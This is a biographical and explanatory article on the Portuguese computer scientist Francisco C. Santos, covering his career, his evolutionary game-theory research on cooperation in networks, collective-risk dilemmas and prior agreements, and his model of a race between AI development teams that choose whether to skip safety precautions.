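# Francisco C. Santos: career, research on cooperation and models of AI development

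## Career: from particle physics to the University of Lisbon

Francisco C. Santos (Francisco João Duarte Cordeiro Correia dos Santos) is a Portuguese computer scientist who studies cooperation, or why people, animals or machines help others at a loss to themselves, and under what conditions they stop. He is Full Professor at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, a researcher at the Lisbon computing institute INESC-ID, and a Vice-Rector of the university. He mainly uses evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population whose members tend to copy those who are more successful.

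This work led Santos to write about AI developers. A company that skips safety checks can release its product sooner, but if every company skips them, the companies and the public all face a larger risk. Researchers call this a social dilemma, a situation in which individuals acting in their own interest leave the group worse off. Santos had published on such dilemmas for fifteen years, including in climate agreements, when he published a model of competing AI teams with The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts in 2020.

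Two other researchers have similar names. Fernando P. Santos is a former doctoral student of Francisco C. Santos and co-authored many of his papers. Francisco Santos, a mathematician in a different field, found the first counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture about the geometry of polyhedra.

### Physics in Lisbon, computer science in Brussels

Santos completed his first degree, in physics with a minor in computational physics, at the University of Lisbon in 2004. His CV on Ciência Vitae, Portugal's national CV platform for researchers, lists him as an undergraduate researcher at one of the university's mathematics centres from May 2003 to November 2004.

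His first research was in particle physics. In 2005 he and Luís Bento published "Neutrino helicity asymmetries in leptogenesis" in *Physical Review D*. Leptogenesis is a proposed explanation of why the universe contains matter and hardly any antimatter. Under this proposal, processes in the early universe produced slightly more leptons (the family of particles that includes electrons and neutrinos) than antileptons, and part of that surplus then turned into the surplus of ordinary matter. Helicity describes whether a particle's spin points along its direction of motion or against it.

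The neutrino paper is the oldest entry on Instituto Superior Técnico's publications page for Santos. His first papers with Jorge M. Pacheco, who became his most frequent co-author, also appeared in 2005, and one of them, in *Physical Review Letters*, dealt with cooperation on networks. Santos had already left Lisbon when these papers appeared. In January 2005 he had started a doctorate at IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, on a Marie Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who train abroad.

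He wrote two theses there. "Games on graphs" (2006) earned him a diploma equivalent to a master's degree. A graph is a set of points joined by lines; here each point is a player, and each line joins two players who meet. His doctoral thesis, "Topological evolution: from biology to social sciences", followed in 2007. Topology here means the pattern of the links. His papers from those years include work on the biological side. With Emma Hart and Hugues Bersini, he modelled networks of antibodies that recognise one another, and with Bersini and Lenaerts he modelled the growth of biochemical networks. His first paper with Lenaerts appeared in 2005, fifteen years before they wrote about AI together.

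After his doctorate, Santos stayed in Brussels as a researcher in the university's Machine Learning Group from July 2007 to the end of 2010, with a post from the Belgian research fund FRS-FNRS. His CV lists him at NOVA University in Lisbon from January 2010 to January 2012, overlapping with the Brussels post by a year. At NOVA he belonged to the Centre for Artificial Intelligence, and his first papers with Han and Pereira came out in 2011. They were about players who try to work out what another player intends before deciding whether to cooperate. By 2013 Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts were publishing together on agreements that players make before a game. The AI paper of 2020 lists the same four names in the same order.

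### Professor at Instituto Superior Técnico

Santos joined INESC-ID in January 2012 and became an assistant professor at IST a month later. He became associate professor in April 2015, obtained the *agregação* (the Portuguese habilitation, a qualification above the doctorate) in September 2020, and has been full professor since July 2021. He coordinated INESC-ID's group on Artificial Intelligence for People and Society and IST's doctoral programme in computer science until he took public office in 2022. He also helped to found IST's master's degree in data science and engineering and directed the school's kindergarten.

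In his Instituto Superior Técnico profile, *Francisco Correia dos Santos*, he describes his research as a set of questions about why people help each other, how social norms evolve, what allows institutions to form and last, and how technology changes all this. According to his biography at Universidade Católica Portuguesa, his methods combine artificial intelligence, mathematical biology, experimental economics and statistical physics. A 2009 study of cancer treats normal and malignant cells as players in a game, and a 2018 paper treats the adoption of electric vehicles as an evolutionary game. The same mathematics applies in both cases because it needs only a population, a set of behaviours and a payoff for each behaviour.

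Santos has also co-written papers that have little to do with games, on robots that estimate their position by imitating one another, the trading networks of the first global market, wildfire management and public transport. The publications page lists 208 entries, including the two theses, and his CV gives a total of about 190 articles. Both counts mix journal articles with conference papers and short abstracts, and several results appear more than once in different forms, so the counts reflect the range of his work better than the number of separate findings. According to his CV, he has supervised or co-supervised ten doctoral students and more than forty master's theses.

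### Public office

On 1 July 2022 Santos became vice-president of the Portuguese Foundation for Science and Technology (FCT), the country's main public funder of research (INESC-ID, 2022). He joined the board under a new president, the environmental biotechnologist Madalena Alves. He had already assessed research proposals for FCT and for funders in Belgium, the Netherlands, Hungary and Cyprus.

His duties at FCT covered research careers, research and innovation projects, advanced training, and digital infrastructures and services, the area closest to his own discipline. The post concerned the conditions under which Portuguese scientists work, not the regulation of AI companies. His models of AI development came from his academic research, most of which he did before taking the post.

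Santos left FCT in 2025 to become Vice-Rector of the University of Lisbon. In an official notice dated 30 December 2025, FCT (2026) replaced him on the jury of a competition for research posts because he had left the vice-presidency and because the initial phase of his new duties was hard to combine with such a long and demanding competition. The reference to an initial phase suggests that his appointment was recent. It probably came with the second term of the rector, Luís Ferreira, whom the university's General Council re-elected in September 2025. Ferreira was due to be sworn in on 25 September, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Luís Ferreira was re-elected Rector of Universidade de Lisboa*.

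ULisboa's biography, *Francisco Correia dos Santos*, lists him as Vice-Rector without naming a portfolio. Although Santos has worked at FCT, the vice-rector for research and innovation is Cecília Rodrigues (ULisboa, 2026).

### Honours

In 2016 Santos received the computer science prize that the University of Lisbon awards with the bank Caixa Geral de Depósitos. These prizes reward research and are meant to encourage the university's scientists to publish in respected international journals. In 2017 the German Physical Society gave Santos, who has a physics degree and a doctorate in computer science, its Young Scientist Award for Socio- and Econophysics. These fields apply the methods of physics, especially those for describing very large numbers of interacting particles, to societies and markets. The Lisbon Academy of Sciences also elected him a junior fellow for 2017–2020.

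In 2018, Ana Paiva, Fernando P. Santos and Francisco C. Santos won the prize for the best "blue sky" paper, a category for ideas about where research should go next, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Their paper, "Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents", was about using machines to encourage people to cooperate.

IST's Pedagogical Council gave Santos its Outstanding Teaching Award in 2022. He has also received the school's teaching excellence award, which is based on student evaluations, for every year he has taught there.

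### The game behind the research

Most of the models that Santos has worked on can be understood from one small game. Two players hold one euro each. Each may keep the euro or give it up, and for every euro given up the other player receives three. They choose at the same time. To give is to cooperate, to keep is to defect, and the first player ends up with these amounts in euros:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
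|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

Defecting brings a player one euro more whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who cares only about the money will therefore defect. But if both defect, they get one euro each, when they could have had three. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. The exact sums can vary as long as defecting against a cooperator pays best, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and finally cooperating with a defector.

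Changing one or two entries in the table gives a different problem. If defecting against a cooperator earned 2 instead of 4, each player would do best to match the other, and the difficulty would be trusting the other to cooperate. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Swapping the 0 and the 1 in the original table instead gives the Snowdrift game, in which each player does best to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. In the example that gives the game its name, someone has to clear the road, and each driver would prefer that the other do it. Santos has worked on all three games, and much of the argument over any real case is about which of them it resembles.

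Evolutionary game theory extends the game from two people to a whole population. Suppose the population is large and fully mixed, meaning everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and let *x* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator then earns 3*x* euros on average and a defector earns 3*x* + 1. With 80% cooperators, a cooperator averages 2.40 euros and a defector 3.40; with 20%, the averages are 0.60 and 1.60. Both earn more when the share of cooperators is higher, but a defector always earns one euro more than a cooperator on average.

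The players need not calculate any of this. They only look at one another. In the imitation rule common in this research, chance picks two members of the population, A and B, and A copies B's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*f*B − *f*A)))

where *f*A and *f*B are the two players' payoffs and β is the strength of imitation. Physicists know the formula as the Fermi function, which in statistical physics gives the chance that a particle occupies a given energy level. When β is zero, payoffs make no difference and A copies B half the time. When β is 1, a cooperator who looks at a defector, and sees someone one euro richer, switches with a probability of 73%, whereas a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with a probability of only 27%. At a β of 5 the figures are 99.3% and 0.7%, and mistakes have almost disappeared.

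Defection spreads because of that imbalance. Cooperators look at defectors exactly as often as defectors look at cooperators, but the cooperators are more likely to switch. With β at 1, a population that starts with 90% cooperators is down to 10% by the time each member has had, on average, nine or ten chances to copy someone. The average payoff falls from 2.80 euros to 1.20 over the same period, even though most of those who switched had copied someone better off than themselves.

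Luck also matters in a small population, since players sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. Researchers usually measure this by placing one newcomer in a population that all behaves the same way and working out how often the newcomer's behaviour takes over. If payoffs made no difference, one newcomer among 100 people would succeed once in a hundred tries. In the game above, with weak imitation (β of 0.1), a lone defector among 99 cooperators succeeds about one time in ten, while a lone cooperator among 99 defectors succeeds less than once in 200,000. The AI race model uses the same kind of comparison, where the newcomer is a developer that behaves differently from its rivals.

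Under this rule, players look back at what others have earned. They do not plan ahead, make promises or hold grudges unless the modeller adds a strategy for doing so. The bleak result also depends on the assumption of full mixing, whereas real people deal mostly with the same few neighbours, colleagues or trading partners, and some have far more of these than others. Santos and Pacheco started from these patterns of contact in 2005.

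## Research on cooperation: networks, shared risk and commitments

In 2005 Santos and Pacheco published "Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation" in *Physical Review Letters*. In a scale-free network, most members have few links and a small number, the hubs, have very many. Santos and Pacheco put players of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game on such a network and let them play only with the members they were linked to. Cooperation became the dominant behaviour across the whole range of payoffs they tried.

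Santos and Pacheco worked with Tom Lenaerts, who was also in Brussels, on a broader study. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) added the Stag Hunt and compared several kinds of network. Google Scholar later listed it among ten classic papers in game theory and decision science.

### How well-connected cooperators win

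To compare the games, Santos and colleagues fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and the payoff for mutual defection at 0. The games then differ only in *T*, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and *S*, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The researchers varied *T* from 0 to 2 and *S* from −1 to 1. On this scale, the game with one-euro gifts has a *T* of 1.5 and an *S* of −0.5.

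The population had 10,000 members with four links each on average, and half of them, chosen at random, began as cooperators. In every generation, each member played once with each neighbour and added up the payoffs. Each member *x* then looked at one neighbour *y*, chosen at random. If *y* had earned more, *x* copied *y*'s behaviour with probability

(*P*y − *P*x) / (*k* × *D*)

where *P*x and *P*y are the two totals, *k* is the number of links of whichever player has more, and *D* is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Unlike under the Fermi rule, nobody copies a neighbour who has done worse. The simulations ran for 10,000 generations before the researchers began to count cooperators, and they ran 100 simulations for each pair of *T* and *S*.

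Suppose a cooperator and a defector are hubs, each with 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, in the game where *T* is 1.5 and *S* is −0.5. The cooperator earns 25 × 1 − 25 × 0.5 = 12.5. The defector earns 25 × 1.5 = 37.5, three times as much. An ordinary member with four neighbours, two of them cooperators, earns 1 by cooperating or 3 by defecting. Both hubs therefore earn more than their neighbours, who start to copy them.

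This lowers the defector's payoff, because its neighbours become defectors too and it earns nothing from them. When only five cooperators remain around it, it earns 7.5. The cooperating hub gains 1.5 from every neighbour who copies it, and earns 42.5 when it has 45 cooperators around it. If the two hubs are neighbours and the defector now compares its payoff with the cooperator's, it switches to cooperation with a probability of 35%.

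The cooperating hub has to survive the early period, when the defecting hub is richer. It usually does, because a hub with 50 neighbours looks at any one of them only once in 50 generations on average, and even then it would copy the defector only a quarter of the time. Members with four neighbours look at a given hub every fourth generation on average, so they change much sooner. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009) derived the same order of events in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*. A cooperating hub first converts its neighbours with few connections, and with their support it can then convert another hub.

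The 2006 results for the three games were:

| Network | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully mixed** | Both behaviours coexist | Cooperators win only if 1 + *S* is greater than *T* | Cooperators die out |
| **Random, with similar numbers of links** | Defectors prevail only at high *T* | Cooperators can hold out beyond that limit | Cooperators survive in part of the range |
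| **Scale-free, links shuffled** | Cooperators dominate | Both can coexist beyond that limit | Both coexist over a wider range |
| **Scale-free, as grown** | Defectors die out | Defectors die out | Cooperators withstand larger losses from being exploited |

The researchers grew the first scale-free network by adding members one at a time, with newcomers more likely to link to those who already had many links. The oldest members became hubs, and most of these hubs had links to one another. Shuffling the ends of the links produced the second network, which differed only in who was linked to whom, since each member kept the same number of links. This broke up the group of linked hubs and reduced cooperation. The number of hubs is therefore only part of the explanation, because cooperating hubs also do better when they are neighbours.

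Even on the most favourable network, a large loss from being exploited (a negative *S*) could prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This loss was a greater obstacle than a high payoff for exploiting a cooperator (*T*). The results held in populations of up to 100,000, but in populations of only 100, chance made the outcome of any one run hard to predict.

Pacheco and colleagues also found that, across a scale-free network as a whole, cooperators tended to lose ground when they were rare but gain it once their share passed a critical level. Each pair of neighbours still faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the population behaved as if its problem were to get enough cooperators together. This effect depends on hubs. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) showed in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* that when everyone has a similar number of links, the population instead settles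 into a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

### Changing partners and sharing contributions

The networks in these simulations were sparse and never changed. Pacheco and colleagues found that cooperation could hardly survive once the average number of links rose above ten. Many real networks are denser. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) cite an average of 30 links among film actors and 15 among biologists who write papers together. They conclude that a fixed network cannot explain cooperation at such densities.

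They therefore let a player with a defecting neighbour try to replace that link with one to a randomly chosen neighbour of the defector. The defector's neighbours are a sensible place to look for a new partner, since defectors also seek out cooperators. If the two players disagreed about the link, the one with the higher payoff was more likely to get its way.

The outcome depended on how fast players changed partners compared with how fast they changed behaviour. With 1,000 players and 30 links each, cooperators eliminated defectors once partner changes were about four times as fast as behaviour changes. They did so even in the hardest game tested, where cooperating gave the other player only twice what the cooperator gave up. A well-known rule for fixed networks requires that ratio to exceed the average number of links, which here is 30. The necessary speed rises with the number of links,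 because there are more bad ones to replace.

In a 2008 paper in *Nature*, Santos and Pacheco changed what cooperators give. Their co-author was Marta D. Santos, a physics student in Lisbon who was about to finish her degree and had not published before. They now used a public goods game, in which members of a group may pay into a common pot. The pot then grows and is divided equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. Each player belonged to one group centred on themselves and one centred on each neighbour, so a player with 50 neighbours was in 51 groups.

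If cooperators pay the same amount into every group, a player in 51 groups pays 51 times. If they instead divide one fixed sum among their groups, each of that player's groups gets a fifty-first of it. Cooperation did much better under the second rule. The Université Libre de Bruxelles wrote in its press release on the finding, *Seeking the roots of collective cooperation* (2008), that cooperation flourishes when the act of giving matters more than the amount. It also called the model's extremes "caricatures of social systems", with real life somewhere between them.

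Pacheco and colleagues compare this to a celebrity's donation to charity. The sum may be small for the celebrity, but admirers copy the decision to give. In their two-player version, dividing a fixed sum allowed cooperation to survive with about four times as many links as before. On a sparse network of 500 players, about three cooperators or fewer were enough for cooperation to start spreading.

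### Costly links and human players

Hubs in these models earn high payoffs mainly because they play so many games. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda subtracted a fixed amount per link from every player's payoff, whatever the player did in the game. If everyone has eight links, this makes no difference, since all payoffs fall equally. On a scale-free network, hubs lose the most. At 0.3 per link, the payoff of the cooperating hub described above falls from 12.5 to −2.5, while that of a defector with four links falls only from 3 to 1.8, so the hub now has reason to copy the defector.

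Masuda simulated 5,000 players with an average of eight links each, in a milder Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator neither gains nor loses against a defector. The advantage of scale-free networks began to shrink at a charge of 0.24, about a quarter of what each player earns from mutual cooperation. At 0.3 the networks helped only if *T* was no higher than 1.4, and at 0.6 only if it was no higher than 1.1. At a charge of 1 the advantage disappeared. Setting the payoff for mutual defection at zero is harmless in a fully mixed population, but on a network with hubs it amounts to assuming that links carry no charge.

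Having players compare their average payoff per link instead of their total has a similar effect: the cooperating hub then has 0.25 and the small defector 0.75. *Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner's Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks* reports that under averaged payoffs cooperation does not emerge even in the milder game. The result also depends on how players choose whom to copy, according to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, a direct response to the 2005 paper.

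Santos and colleagues had tested other rules in 2006 and found the same pattern, but only with rules under which players never copy someone poorer and are more likely to copy someone much richer. Pacheco and colleagues later acknowledged that the choice of rule affects the outcome. Their fixed-sum model partly addresses costs, since a hub's total cost no longer rises with its number of neighbours, but it does not address Masuda's charge, which also applies to defectors.

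Experiments with people pose a more serious problem. In a 2012 *PNAS* study, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma on two networks, a square grid and one where some players had more links than others. Many players cooperated at first but drifted towards defection on both networks, and the unequal network did not increase cooperation.

This is probably because people did not behave like the players in the models. In a companion study, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues modelled a population of cooperators, defectors and "moody conditional cooperators", who respond both to how many neighbours cooperated in the previous round and to their own action in that round. In this population, the network neither helped nor harmed cooperation compared with full mixing. A hub's wealth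 can spread cooperation only if its neighbours notice the wealth and copy the behaviour they think produced it. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) offers a different account, in which people learn from their own results.

One reply is that the experiment was too short. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* (2018) points out that the players played a single game of fewer than 71 rounds, and argues that unequal networks do help cooperation when links are also sparse. The 2006 simulations ran for thousands of generations, but a longer experiment would support the hub explanation only if players also began to copy their richer neighbours. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014) tried another setting because of the experiment and found that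 random networks could do better than scale-free ones. They suggest that unequal numbers of links may be neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread cooperation.

### Shared risk

In climate agreements, a group that does too little may lose what its members saved by not contributing. The Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out this risk. Santos and Pacheco studied it as a collective-risk dilemma in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (2011). Each of a group's *N* members starts with the same amount of money. Cooperators give up a fraction *c* of it, and defectors give nothing. If at least *M* members contribute, everyone keeps their remaining money. If fewer do, everyone loses it with probability *r*, the risk.

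A contribution makes a difference only if exactly *M* − 1 of the other members contribute. With one contributor fewer the group fails anyway, and with one more it succeeds anyway. In a large population where a share *x* cooperates, the probability of being decisive is

Γ(*x*) = C(*N* − 1, *M* − 1) × *x*^(*M* − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(*N* − *M*)

where C(*N* − 1, *M* − 1) counts the ways to pick *M* − 1 contributors from the other *N* − 1 members. Cooperators do better than defectors when *r* × Γ(*x*) is greater than *c*, in other words when the expected loss that a contribution prevents is larger than the contribution.

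In groups of six that need three contributors, with a contribution of 10%, the chance that one member's contribution decides the outcome peaks at about 35%, when 40% of the population cooperates. If the risk of losing everything after a failure is below 29%, contributing never benefits the contributor and cooperation dies out. If that loss is certain, contributing is beneficial whenever between 12% and 74% of the population cooperates. Cooperation then moves towards 74% if it starts above 12%, and dies out if it starts lower. At a risk of 50%, the two limits are 20% and 63%. Greater risk thus makes cooperation easier to start and raises the level at which it settles.

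In a small population, chance can carry players over the lower limit. Santos and Pacheco simulated 50 players who sometimes made mistakes or tried the other behaviour at random. When the risk was high, cooperators were in the majority most of the time, regardless of how many there were at the start.

Small groups did better than large ones, both when the threshold stayed at two contributors and when it was always half the group, because a single contribution is more likely to be decisive in a small group. With a threshold of half the group, the chance of being decisive can reach 44% in a group of four but only about 12% in a group of 48. At a contribution of 10%, the larger group needs a risk of at least 86% before contributing can benefit a member. When Santos and Pacheco used a scale-free network to give groups different sizes, cooperation rose further at high risk. Large groups easily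 met a fixed threshold of three, which gave high payoffs to the hubs at their centres, and members of smaller groups then copied the hubs that cooperated.

Based on this, Santos and Pacheco suggested that several regional climate agreements might work better than one world summit, especially where the risk is high and the targets are demanding. The model gives only limited support for that advice, because each group's fate in it depends entirely on its own contributors, whereas a region that cuts its emissions is still exposed to everyone else's. Santos and Pacheco also note that countries have more information than the model's players, can choose how much to contribute, and can reward or punish one another. They later worked on some of these gaps. With Vítor Vasconcelos they studied local institutions that punish free riders (2013), and with Vasconcelos and the ecologist Simon Levin they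 studied rich and poor participants (2014).

### Agreements before the game

Santos and Pacheco also studied reputation, first with Fabio Chalub in 2006 and later with Fernando P. Santos, including a 2018 paper on social norms in *Nature*. Santos began to publish with Han and Pereira at NOVA, Pereira's university. Han and Pereira studied what players can find out or agree on before they act. The three first wrote about recognising intentions, then turned to commitments in 2012. Lenaerts joined them for *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), after Han had moved to Brussels.

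In that paper, Han and colleagues studied players who propose an agreement before the game. The proposer pays to arrange it, and anyone who accepts and then defects owes compensation. The researchers compared this with costly punishment, where players make no agreement but can pay to harm a defector afterwards. Prior agreements produced substantial cooperation as long as the cost of arranging them stayed within certain limits.

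The game with one-euro gifts shows what the limits are for. Suppose an agreement costs 0.40 euros to arrange, and two proposers who meet split the cost. Proposers cooperate only under an agreement. Their most obvious enemies are cheats, who accept every agreement and then defect. In a population split evenly between proposers and cheats, with compensation of 2 euros, the payoffs are:

| | Meets a proposer | Meets a cheat | Average |
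|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 2.80 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| **Cheat** | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Proposers earn more on average than cheats. If compensation is only 1 euro, proposers average 1.70 euros and cheats 2.00, so cheating spreads. The two groups earn the same when compensation is 1.30 euros.

Compensation doesn't deter another kind of free rider, who honours agreements but never pays to arrange one. These players earn 3 euros with a proposer and 1 euro with each other, for an average of 2.00 in an evenly split population. Proposers average 2.70 when an agreement costs 0.40 euros, but only about 1.88 when it costs 1.50, and they earn more than these free riders only if the cost is below 1.33 euros. Proposers therefore do better than both kinds of free rider only if agreements are cheap enough to arrange and compensation is high enough to make cheating unprofitable.

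Later work that Santos did not co-write supports the same condition. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* finds that it also holds when players meet repeatedly, though a high arrangement cost matters less because one agreement covers several rounds. The most successful players in that study proposed agreements, kept them, and stopped cooperating with anyone who broke one. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a retrospective on the research, concludes that prior agreements promote cooperation better than punishment alone, but that penalties should not be too high.

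The calculation assumes that cheats pay what they owe, but in practice someone has to make them. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* distinguishes promises, which people keep to protect their reputations, from commitments that a third party enforces with fines or imprisonment. Such enforcement can make a commitment more credible and spare the injured party the burden of punishing the offender, but it requires an institution with the power to collect what is owed.

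## How the AI race model came about and what it shows

Santos began studying AI development through colleagues who already had a grant for it. The grant came from the Future of Life Institute (2018), a volunteer-run organisation that works to reduce threats to human survival, especially from advanced AI. In July 2018 the institute announced a second round of research grants, funded from the $10 million that Elon Musk had pledged to AI safety. This round focused on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks. Ten projects shared about $2 million, according to the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

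One of them was a project on AI races led by Han at Teesside University in England. The Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) lists a recommended amount of $224,747. Vrije Universiteit Brussel names Han, Pereira and Lenaerts as the applicants. The project ran from 30 November 2018 to 31 July 2021, according to Teesside.

In January 2019, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts published a research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. It proposed modelling teams that choose in each round between following safety precautions (SAFE) and skipping them to move faster (UNSAFE). An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had shown why a team might skimp on safety to finish first, but left out how teams change their behaviour over time. The agenda also cites the 2011 climate model by Santos and Pacheco, mainly for contrast,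 since Han and colleagues expected the risk in an AI race to fall more on the individual developer than on the whole group.

Santos first appears as a co-author on *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a preprint dated 26 July 2019 that contains the first full version of the model. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final paper, *To Regulate or Not*, in 2020. Its preprint, revised in January 2020 (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges the institute's grant to Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, and Portuguese public research funding for Santos.

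### The rules of the race

In the AI race model (DSAIR, in its authors' abbreviation), two teams compete to be the first to dominate some field through AI. The example values below are ones that Han and colleagues used:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ***W*** | Rounds that a SAFE team needs to finish | 100 |
| ***b*** | Income that the teams share in each round | 4 |
| ***B*** | Final prize | 10,000 |
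| ***c*** | Cost of safety in each round | 1 |
| ***s*** | Speed of an UNSAFE team, if a SAFE team's speed is 1 | 1.5 |
| ***p*fo** | Probability that a round of UNSAFE play comes to light | 0.5 |
| ***p*r** | Probability that a team that always plays UNSAFE suffers a disaster | varies |

The teams share each round's income in proportion to their speed. If an UNSAFE team is caught, it earns nothing in that round and a SAFE rival takes all the income. The team that finishes first wins the prize, and teams that finish together split it. A disaster wipes out everything a team has earned. A team that plays UNSAFE in half its rounds faces half the disaster risk *p*r, and a team that always plays SAFE faces none.

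Some teams always play SAFE and others always play UNSAFE. Conditionally safe teams play SAFE in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. As in the two-player game with one-euro gifts, members of a fully mixed population tend to copy those who earn more.

### When UNSAFE play takes over

Two SAFE teams finish together after 100 rounds, so each team's half of the prize comes to 50 per round. Each also earns 2 in round income and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51 per round. Two UNSAFE teams finish after about 67 rounds, so each team's half of the prize comes to 75 per round. Each also earns an average of 1.5 in round income after allowing for detection. They keep the total only if no disaster occurs, so each earns (1 − *p*r) × 76.5 per round on average.

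All-SAFE play pays more when 51 is greater than (1 − *p*r) × 76.5, which means a risk above one third. In the early regime, where the prize is near enough to outweigh the income of each round, the general condition is

*p*r > 1 − 1/*s*

To spread, SAFE play must also hold up against UNSAFE play. An UNSAFE team that races a SAFE one wins the whole prize and earns (1 − *p*r) × 151.2 per round. The SAFE team earns 1.8. These are the results at two levels of risk, with conditionally safe teams left out:

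| | Meets a SAFE team | Meets an UNSAFE team | Average in an evenly split population |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 51 | 1.8 | 26.4 |
| **UNSAFE, risk 0.6** | 60.5 | 30.6 | 45.5 |
| **UNSAFE, risk 0.9** | 15.1 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

At a risk of 0.6, UNSAFE play takes over the population, although everyone then earns 30.6 instead of 51. At 0.9, SAFE play wins. The comparison in the last column decides which strategy is risk-dominant, meaning that in a large population it is more likely to take over from its rival than the rival is from it. In the early regime, SAFE play is risk-dominant when

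*p*r > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The 3 in the condition comes from how teams divide the prize. An UNSAFE team wins a whole prize against a SAFE rival and half a prize against an UNSAFE one, for a total of one and a half. A SAFE team wins half a prize against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one, so its total is a third as large. With a speed of 1.5, the condition gives a limit of 0.78, or about 0.77 with round income included.

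Han and colleagues divide the early regime into three zones:

| Zone | Risk when *s* is 1.5 | What spreads | What pays the teams more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Innovation** | Below 0.33 | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| **Dilemma** | 0.33 to 0.78 | UNSAFE | SAFE |
| **Compliance** | Above 0.78 | SAFE | SAFE |

They conclude that regulation to restrain UNSAFE play would help only in the dilemma zone. It would have no effect in the compliance zone and could make the teams poorer in the innovation zone. The change at the upper limit is quite abrupt. In the 2019 preprint, Han and colleagues found that with weak imitation (β of 0.01), the population spent 81% of its time in all-UNSAFE play at a risk of 0.75, and practically none at 0.9.

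Conditionally safe teams barely change these limits. Such a team falls behind an UNSAFE rival in the first round and cannot catch up by then matching the rival's speed. Copying a rival's behaviour, a well-known route to cooperation in repeated games, fails here because falling behind in one round is enough to lose the whole prize.

More competitors make the dilemma worse. With *N* teams, the upper limit becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For five teams it is 0.94, while the lower limit stays at 0.33. A larger group is more likely to include at least one UNSAFE team, which then beats all the SAFE ones. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used an economic model to reach the related conclusion that dividing an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

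### Why the advice reverses in a long race

In the late regime, the prize is too distant to matter much. If the race takes a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round. Teams' payoffs therefore come mainly from what they earn each round, and speed matters less than the chance of detection.

With the other example values unchanged, each team now earns about 1 per round if all play SAFE and (1 − *p*r) × 1.5 if all play UNSAFE. As a group, the teams still earn more by playing UNSAFE if the risk is below one third. But SAFE play spreads at any level of risk. When a SAFE team meets an UNSAFE one, half the time the UNSAFE team is caught and the SAFE team takes the whole income, so the SAFE team averages 1.8 per round and the UNSAFE team at most 1.2.

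At a risk of 0.1, for instance, the population settles on SAFE play and earns 1, although it could earn 1.35 with UNSAFE play. The dilemma is now too much caution, and Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking, for example by reducing monitoring. Without monitoring, UNSAFE play would spread at this level of risk and earn 1.8. They did not draw this conclusion in the July 2019 preprint, where they stressed that conditionally safe teams could keep UNSAFE play in check in a long race even under weak monitoring, so safety would need less outside support.

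Part of the late dilemma zone depends on a doubtful entry in the payoff table of the January 2020 version. A conditionally safe team facing one that always plays UNSAFE will itself play UNSAFE in every round after the first. Under the model's rule, it should then bear almost the full risk of disaster, but its payoff in the table includes no deduction for that risk.

With a detection probability of 0.1 and a risk of 0.4, the always UNSAFE team earns about 1.19 per round, while its conditionally safe opponent earns 1.98 for nearly the same conduct. This is why conditionally safe teams can spread here although all-UNSAFE play would earn more. If conditionally safe teams also bore the risk, they would spread only where all-SAFE play is better for the group, and this conflict would disappear. The conflict caused by always SAFE teams would remain, but with these values it arises only at detection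 probabilities above about 0.18. The case for promoting risk-taking is therefore weakest where monitoring is poor.

### What the payoffs leave out

Social welfare in the model is the average payoff of the competing teams. It leaves out customers, workers, bystanders and people harmed in a disaster. The boundary between innovation and dilemma therefore marks where UNSAFE play stops benefiting the developers as a group, which can be far from the point where it becomes bad for society as a whole.

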